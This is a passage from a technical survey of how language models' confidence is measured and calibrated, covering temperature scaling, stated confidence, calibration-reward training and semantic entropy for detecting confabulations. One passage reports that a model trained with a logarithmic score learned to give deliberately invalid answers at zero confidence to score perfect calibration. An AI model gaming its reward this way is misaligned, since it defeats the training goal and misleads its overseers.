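The labels of the two fixed temperatures are probably swapped. A lower temperature makes the samples more alike and so raises confidence, which should worsen an overconfident model's calibration, yet the results listed for 0.5 are better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was exactly 1.00 under several of the other formulas, and most of those results almost equal the ones listed for 0.5. The safest comparison is therefore between the fitted temperature and the better of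 the two fixed ones.

In that comparison, the fitted temperature roughly halved the calibration error for Qwen on both fact datasets and cut it by almost two thirds for Llama on Natural Questions. It made no real difference for Ministral on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, it made calibration slightly worse for Llama and Qwen and clearly worse for Ministral. The models answered about 95% of those questions correctly and were already well calibrated, so a temperature above 1 probably made them underconfident.

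Discrimination usually improved too. On SQuAD, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Qwen, but on Natural Questions, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.73 for Ministral. The fitted temperature also generally raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning.

Temperature scaling can improve AUROC here because the temperature is applied before the model generates its answers, so it changes which answers are sampled. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.9 on another, with a single alternative each time. The chance that all ten samples agree is 90% on the first question and 35% on the second, and when both happen, the two questions tie at a confidence of 1. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.75, and the chances of full agreement fall to 38% and 6%. Such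 ties therefore become less common, and confidence can more often rank one answer above the other.

### Why one temperature can beat a flexible correction

Lamb and colleagues attribute the result to what the flexible methods can learn. Most tokens in an answer are filler, such as "the" or a full stop, and few convey the fact. A network with millions of parameters can reduce its loss by fitting the filler, without making confidence in the meaning better calibrated. A single temperature must suit all tokens at once. The training losses are consistent with this explanation. The token-by-token method often reached a training loss near zero but did worse on the test than the single temperature, which had a higher training loss. Platt scaling has a different weakness, because its separate shifts can make a common word more probable than the one that gives the answer.

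The evidence for the filler explanation is indirect, since a near-zero training loss shows overfitting but not which tokens caused it. Each method was also trained at only one learning rate, or step size, and the other two methods used a tenth of the rate used for the single temperature. If the labels are swapped, Platt scaling barely differed from an unchanged model at a temperature of 1, so it may have needed larger steps or longer training. The comparison shows that the single temperature is easy to get right, but it is weaker evidence that more flexible corrections must fail.

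### Token probabilities over a whole mathematical solution

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined answers that come with long working. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) give detailed results in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, which appears to be a later version of the same study. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 2,000 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), the harder GSMHard and the simpler SVAMP.

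Single-pass estimators reuse the token probabilities from the original answer, so they need almost no extra computation. They can count the tokens of the final answer alone or of the whole solution, and combine their probabilities with a plain average or a geometric mean, which a few improbable tokens lower more. Multi-pass estimators, such as P(True) and one based on dropout, run the model again. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network.

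For the dropout estimate, the solution stays fixed while the model reads it several times with different parts switched off. Each pass $k$ gives probabilities $p_k$ for the answer token. The disagreement between $K$ passes is the entropy of their average $\bar p$ minus the average of their entropies:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

If one pass gives two options 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each option, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each pass has an entropy of 0.33 on its own. The disagreement is 0.37, and the confidence is one minus the disagreement, or 0.63. If both passes give 0.9 and 0.1, the disagreement is zero and the confidence is 1. The estimate became stable after about five passes.

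The table shows the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard.

| Source of confidence | GSM8K | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, average | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| Whole solution, average | 0.053 | 0.457 |
| Whole solution, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.320 |
| P(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 |
| Dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| Answer tokens after temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.091 |
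| Answer tokens after isotonic regression | 0.056 | 0.064 |

The answer tokens are a poor source of confidence estimates because the working usually determines the final number before the model writes it. For Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, their ECE was 0.042, the same as the model's error rate, so nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1. The average over the whole solution had a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. As a solution went on, the running average tended to rise if the final answer was right and fall if it was wrong, though the difference at any one token was small.

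Part of this success is a coincidence, because Llama's average token probability happened to be close to its 82% accuracy on GSM8K. On GSMHard, accuracy was 35%, but an ECE of 0.457 implies that average confidence was still about 0.8. The average token probability of a solution carries information about errors, but its overall level barely changes with the difficulty of the problems.

Dropout had the lowest raw ECE on GSMHard for all five models. Unlike the other raw estimates, however, it used labelled data: Ma and colleagues chose what share of the network to switch off by testing on 100 labelled problems for each model and dataset. When they raised that share from 10% to 15% for Llama on GSM8K, the ECE on those 100 problems rose from 0.159 to 0.510.

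P(True) takes a lot of compute after a long solution because the model has to process everything again. Appending the true-or-false question directly to the original answer avoided 88% of that extra processing. The ECE with this method was as good or better in 10 of the 15 combinations.

Recalibrating with just fifty labelled problems brought a large improvement in many settings, with the fastest gains on GSMHard. Fitting a correction for overconfidence requires examples of mistakes, and fifty random problems from GSMHard contain about 32 of Llama's, compared with about nine from GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration problems that include more errors. Such a sample would overstate how often the model fails, so the fit would have to weight the problems to compensate.

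### What rescaling cannot repair

A strictly increasing correction of one confidence score leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties by merging groups with different scores. Under polarisation, when answers share the same high confidence, correcting the score can at best replace that confidence with the model's overall accuracy.

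Qwen3's answer tokens come close to this case, so their low ECE after recalibration may reflect little more than the overall accuracy. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, treats ECE as secondary. It uses the Brier score and the logarithmic loss as its main measures so that constant, uninformative confidences do not score well.

With three or more options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by their top probability, though not how the options rank within a question. For example, if one question has logits 3, 1 and 1 and another has 3, 1.8 and −5, their top probabilities are 0.79 and 0.77 at a temperature of 1, but 0.58 and 0.64 at a temperature of 2. The order reverses because the higher temperature gives more weight to the number of competitive options. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly.

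Temperature scaling is also limited because it cannot change the order in which a model ranks tokens. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested whether adjusting temperature could make the distribution of a model's outputs match a target as well as further training did. On ten of twelve models it could not, even when the experimenters picked the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight. Most models also stopped producing valid outputs above a temperature of 1.5.

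### Moving a correction to new questions

A correction fitted on one dataset may not work on another. For Llama's P(True), Ma and colleagues fitted Platt scaling with $a$ = 0.53 and $b$ = 0.48 on GSM8K, and with $a$ = 0.57 and $b$ = −1.74 on GSMHard. If the input is the log-odds of P(True), as is usual, a raw value of 0.9 becomes 0.84 with the GSM8K fit and 0.38 with the GSMHard fit. The slopes ($a$) are almost the same, but the shifts ($b$) reflect how often the model is right on each dataset.

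They also tested the corrections for the answer tokens on datasets the corrections had not been fitted on. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on the harder GSMHard for both models tested. For Llama, isotonic regression lowered the ECE by 0.21. When corrections fitted on GSMHard were applied to GSM8K, three of four made calibration worse, and Llama's ECE rose by about 0.2 with either method. A correction fitted on problems the model often gets wrong lowers confidence too much on problems it mostly gets right.

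Applying one model's correction to another can do more damage. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B needed a temperature of 3.9 and Llama only 1.8. Using Qwen's temperature on Llama raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, to 0.824. This ECE equals Llama's accuracy, so its confidence must have fallen to nearly zero on every answer. A high temperature can have this effect because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary. If the top token's logit is 20 above those of 100,000 other tokens, its probability is 0.9998 at a temperature of 1 and less than 0.002 at 3.9.

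Other recent work found the same weakness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a DPO-trained Mistral-7B on questions unlike those used for calibration, and temperature scaling removed only part of its overconfidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits its correction to the agreement between a model's answers instead of to labels. One version, based on token probabilities, did well on familiar data but was worse than the raw probabilities when applied to a different mathematics dataset. For image classifiers, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helped when the images were mildly distorted but could make calibration worse when the distortion was severe.

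Lamb and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a separate temperature for each pair of model and dataset. This seems to have been necessary, since Llama needed a temperature of 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, even though both datasets test recall of short factual answers.

When only the mix of questions changes, an engineer can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that this works only if the calibration set covers the new kinds of question and the chance of a correct answer to a given question has not changed. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes using a fitted correction only within the range of cases on which it was validated, and otherwise abstaining or asking for human review. In Dixon's experiments, the corrected probabilities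 were largely stable when the evidence was reworded but still depended on the order of the evidence.

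## Training a model to state its own chance of being right

Stated confidence is a probability that a model writes in its reply, such as "Confidence: 80%". It applies to the whole answer, whatever the length or wording, and users can ask for it even when a company hides the token probabilities. But the model generates this number like any other text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model's answers are right. Some researchers now train models directly for that match.

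### Asking for a number

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. Many chat models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one as the model's own probability. They compared this with probabilities the models wrote out, either for a single guess or for the most likely of four guesses listed together. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4.

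| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, likeliest of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The other models mostly followed the same pattern. On SciQ, however, Claude 2's single stated number had an ECE of 0.204, slightly worse than the sampled share's 0.181. Asking for four guesses lowered the ECE to 0.048. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer brought no clear improvement.

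Listing four guesses seems to have lowered GPT-4's stated probabilities to a more suitable level without making them more informative. After temperature scaling, its Brier score on SciQ was nearly the same with four guesses (0.185) as with the sampled share (0.186).

Tian and colleagues also let the models choose phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely", and converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. The phrases worked about as well as numbers, but readers don't agree on what they mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a phrase by the range of probabilities that readers might take from it. The method corrects the average of that range with Platt scaling, looks up phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

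The probability a model states can also differ from the probabilities it uses to pick its tokens. If a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it will repeat the figure correctly when asked, but Hu and colleagues report that its token probabilities for heads and tails do not match that figure.

### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced a test of very hard academic questions and reported that the best models of the time had both low accuracy and poor calibration on it. The test now has 2,500 questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists a calibration error next to the accuracy. This error is a relative of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them:

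$$\sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never lower than the ECE for the same bins.

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10% were typical. The table's figures for four OpenAI models come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and the later figures come from the leaderboard. The names of the models from the first half of 2026 come from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

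| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 83% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| Second place, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |
| First place, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |

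Calibration errors have fallen a lot since early 2025, but higher accuracy could account for much of the drop. A model that states 94% confidence in every answer and is right 54.8% of the time has a calibration error of 39%, the same as the model in first place. With o1's accuracy, the same stated confidence would give an error of 86%. The model in second place must have stated lower confidence. Its average can't have been much above 67%, or its error would have been higher than 20%.

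A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's stated confidences carry information. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100. This gave o3 an error of 36%, hardly worse than the 34% from its own confidences, and gave the other three models much lower errors than their own confidences did. o3 had spread its confidences almost evenly over the whole range, and they showed no strong link to its accuracy. On easy school mathematics (GSM8K), o3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 84% when it got 96.7% right. Its calibration error on these problems fell from 24% to 9% when the prompt also asked it to explain its confidence, though it still gave no explanation.

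The organisers' selection of questions also makes models look more overconfident. They considered a question only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance when it was multiple-choice. Even a well-calibrated model will seem overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. Later models took no part in that selection, so the comparison with early 2025 makes them look somewhat better than they are. Still, overconfidence appears on other tests too. Hu and colleagues point out that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model the original study tested.

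### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, guessing a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a reply that contains false statements.

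They propose adding the rules of the game to each question. The prompt would name a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) By comparing a model's answers at several thresholds, a tester could check whether it declines at the right times without ever asking it for a number.

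Kalai and colleagues also argue that a calibrated base model must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. They start from an easier task, which is to classify statements as valid or not. Half the statements in this task are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random plausible errors. Any base model can do this job, because one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The mistakes of this classifier put a floor under the mistakes of the model when it writes text:

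$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, which is small compared with $|E|$ for something like birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the source of the training text. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would reduce the training loss, so training should make $\delta$ small. A classifier that misjudges 10% of the statements then implies that at least about 20% of what the model writes is wrong.

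Errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are simpler to estimate. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates roughly how much of any further text would concern facts the training text lacks, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. A model cannot infer these missing facts, but a calibrated model still writes about them as often as the source text does. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

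A system can still avoid errors under this argument. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes none, but it models ordinary text poorly, so its $\delta$ is large. The errors also need not be confident. A calibrated model without any information about a birthday would spread its probability over all 365 dates, so its samples would disagree. Kalai and colleagues saw this kind of disagreement when they asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Confident errors need some further cause, such as false statements in the training text or post-training that concentrates the probability on one answer.

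### A reward for calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence too, and subtracted its Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

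Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, the reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If the model states 1, the reward is 1 or −1, which averages 0.20. The ordinary reward averages 0.6 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to state one number over the other.

One might worry that the model could cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, which makes its Brier score perfect. But this earns 0 in total. When the model states its true chance $p$, its average reward is

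$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which increases with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

The logarithmic score lacks this property, although it too is a proper scoring rule. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the honest answer's chance of being right is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small guessing game, in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With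 the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not resort to deliberately wrong answers, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the one trained with the Brier score.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

The main experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model had to learn to recognise missing evidence. It wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence in that answer. For comparison, the experiment also trained a second copy of the model with the ordinary right-or-wrong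 reward.

Damani and colleagues then tested both models on HotpotQA and on six tasks not used in training, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. For the ordinary model, they tried three sources of confidence: a number it stated when asked, the average probability of its answer tokens, and a separate classifier of the same size trained to predict whether its answers were right.

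| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New tasks accuracy | New tasks ECE | New tasks AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model), stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
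| Ordinary reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy very little, if at all, and cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. The ordinary model's stated confidence is a weak baseline, though, because the model was never trained to give a number and put nearly all its answers between 90% and 100%. Good calibration in token probabilities doesn't guarantee it in stated confidence. Base models' token probabilities are often well calibrated, but the stated confidence of the base model tested here had an ECE of 0.53.

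On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so they ranked right and wrong answers slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence did. Their ECE on those questions was poor, but isotonic regression can largely correct that kind of error. Much of the benefit of RLCR on familiar questions may therefore be available without new training. RLCR has a clearer advantage on new tasks, where its AUROC of 0.68 was the highest in the comparison.

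An average ECE of 0.21 on the new tasks is still high, and the error varies widely from task to task. On CommonsenseQA, every method got about 90% of the questions right, so the ordinary model's uniformly high confidence looked well calibrated by coincidence. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers per question and added up the confidences of the different answers. Since only one can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on new tasks, so the model was giving high confidence to contradictory answers.

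Both the reward and the written analysis contributed to the result, but the reward mattered more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a mistake, which produced an ECE of 0.31. This is probably because the model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above one half.

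The method also worked on two other models, OLMo-2-7B and, less well, Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with the calibration reward and 0.38 with the ordinary reward. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. Both models' accuracy with the calibration reward stayed within about one and a half points of their accuracy with the ordinary reward, on familiar and new tasks.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy on mathematics was about 73% with either reward, and RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained on 500 example analyses had an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the examples. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised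 accuracy to 49.8%.

### What a model learns when it learns confidence

Good test results do not show whether a model's confidence comes from recognising its own mistakes or from having learned that it is usually right when one answer stands out. To distinguish these possibilities, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. As with P(IK), the prediction came before the answer and from an extra output attached to the network, rather than in written text.

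Because the questions had fixed options, the experimenters could compute two quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Concentration, which they call output consistency, was one minus the entropy of the option probabilities divided by its largest possible value:

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options. It is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The concentration is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. The two quantities differ most on confident errors.

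The models were trained on about 90% of the questions in a dataset and tested on topics left out of training. Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this difference may come from the change of format, since the models wrote their confidence as a number before training and gave it through the extra output afterward.

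On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. It was high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, though accuracy on many questions was far lower. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). Most of the other models showed the same contrast between medicine and arithmetic.

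Yax and colleagues attribute this to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topics closely resembled those used in training, whereas a medical speciality such as ophthalmology has little in common with the others. To check this explanation, they tested every trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy for arithmetic questions but followed concentration for science and medicine questions. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed concentration on every dataset. Across 38,581 individual test questions, the further a question was in meaning from its nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to concentration and the further it was from accuracy.

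The models' confidence also began to follow concentration early in training, while its link to accuracy developed later. When the experimenters attached the extra output halfway through the network instead of at the end, confidence still followed concentration but largely lost its link to accuracy. This fits the idea that the models separately learned a general signal of how settled their answer is and a record of which kinds of question they get wrong, which an outside observer could compile just as well.

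How concentrated a model's probability is on one answer is a reasonable guide to accuracy when the model usually favours the right option, and the correlation between the two was high even on medicine. But concentration cannot distinguish a confident error from a correctly learned fact, since the model puts nearly all the probability on one option in both cases. On unfamiliar topics, training a model to predict its accuracy may therefore improve its average calibration but still leave it highly confident in the answers it reliably gets wrong.

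This is less certain for RLCR, because Damani and colleagues' model reasoned at length and stated its confidence after answering, while the models in Yax and colleagues' experiment did neither. The written analysis might reveal a weak step that the option probabilities would not. However, the calibration reward also depends on knowing which training answers were right, and the model's ECE rose from 0.03 on familiar tasks to 0.21 on new ones. To lower a model's confidence on a particular kind of mistake, developers should include training questions that provoke it. For mistakes they have not anticipated, they need evidence from outside the model.

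## Semantic entropy: the Oxford experiments on short answers

When a language model has no reliable answer to a question, it often gives a different answer each time it is asked. Kuhn and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, turned this variation into a score called semantic entropy, which needs no training or labelled answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined the method and tested it on more models.

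The Oxford researchers designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer "KRAS G12C" on one run, which is right, and "KRAS G12D" on the next. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and mistakes that a model repeats because its training text contained them.

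### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues first had the model answer the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. They also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to the model's most probable answer, and used the score to predict whether this answer was right.

A program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The word "Paris" alone isn't a claim, so the program puts the question in front of each answer before comparing them. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. A second language model checks for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained for this task, and its results matched their own labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and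 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their tests.

The last step is to estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group $C_i$ and divides by the total for all groups:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde p(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde p(s)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

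Here $\tilde p(s)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in answer $s$, which removes the effect of length. Without the division, the group totals could exceed 1. (The 2023 version had no such division and gave every group equal weight in the average.) The discrete version ignores token probabilities and counts answers, where $M$ is the number of samples:

$$P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

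Suppose a model writes ten differently worded answers about the year a bridge opened. Seven of them mean 1932, two mean 1930 and one means 1923. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Over wordings, each of the ten answers has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. It would still be 2.30 if all ten answers meant 1932, while the entropy over meanings would be 0.

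For the standard version, suppose the geometric means of the token probabilities are 0.8 for each of the seven answers that meant 1932, 0.5 for each of the next two and 0.4 for the last one. The group totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4, which give shares of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06 and an entropy of 0.62. This is lower than the entropy of 0.80 from counting answers because the model also assigned higher probabilities to the tokens in the answers that meant 1932.

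### Results on models of 2022 and 2023

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of base models from 2022, with about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. When low entropy was treated as high confidence, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for the largest model they used, which had 30 billion parameters. Using only the number of groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

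Farquhar and colleagues used five question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, SVAMP (school mathematics) and BioASQ (life sciences). They withheld the passages that come with some of these questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all from 2023, answered 400 test questions from each set in full sentences, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. This gave 30 combinations of task and model.

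| Method | Labelled examples it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True), with the sampled answers listed | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, over wordings | None | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 400 | 0.687 |

The classifier predicted from the model's internal state whether the model would answer correctly, and it did worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. The discrete version, which does not need token probabilities, did about as well as the standard one. It could therefore be used in a further experiment on biographies with GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time.

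These figures include all wrong answers, even the repeated ones that the method cannot catch, so they understate how well it detects confabulations. They also put an upper limit on how common repeated errors were. If all ten samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so that answer can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. If this happens for a share $r$ of the wrong answers, the AUROC can't exceed $1 - r/2$. An average of 0.790 means that $r$ was at most 42% on average, so the samples disagreed to some extent on most of these models' errors.

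### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy still works on models from 2024 and 2025 when the questions are short and factual, with one right answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026) tested five of these models on 539 such questions, and semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.73 (GPT-4.1) and 0.85 (Llama 3.3 70B). Asking GPT-4.1 for the probability that its answer was right gave a higher AUROC, 0.92. GPT-4.1 got only 28 questions wrong, so both of its AUROCs are rough estimates.

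The results are weaker on broader collections of questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error-detection methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Over eight question-answering datasets, semantic entropy averaged 0.59 to 0.66, while the average token probability of a single answer reached 0.67 to 0.76. Li and colleagues sampled only five answers per question. Some of their datasets were multiple-choice or supplied a passage containing the answer, which leaves less variation in meaning for semantic entropy to measure.

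Semantic entropy's lowest AUROCs come from GPT-5.4. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the model on seven datasets, most with 150 to 200 questions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. For between 39% and 99% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group. At 99%, the AUROC can't be higher than about 0.51.

However, Pawar and colleagues grouped answers with sufficiently similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of testing for entailment. Two answers that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings, though neither entails the other. One dataset asked for amounts on handwritten cheques and another used financial texts full of similar names and figures, so the program may have put contradictory answers in the same group. The low figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 repeats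 nearly all its mistakes.

### Answers in the wrong group

Grouping by entailment can also make the opposite mistake and separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Plain entropy got this case right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) found that small changes in wording or an additional correct detail can also split a group, which makes the model look more uncertain than it is.

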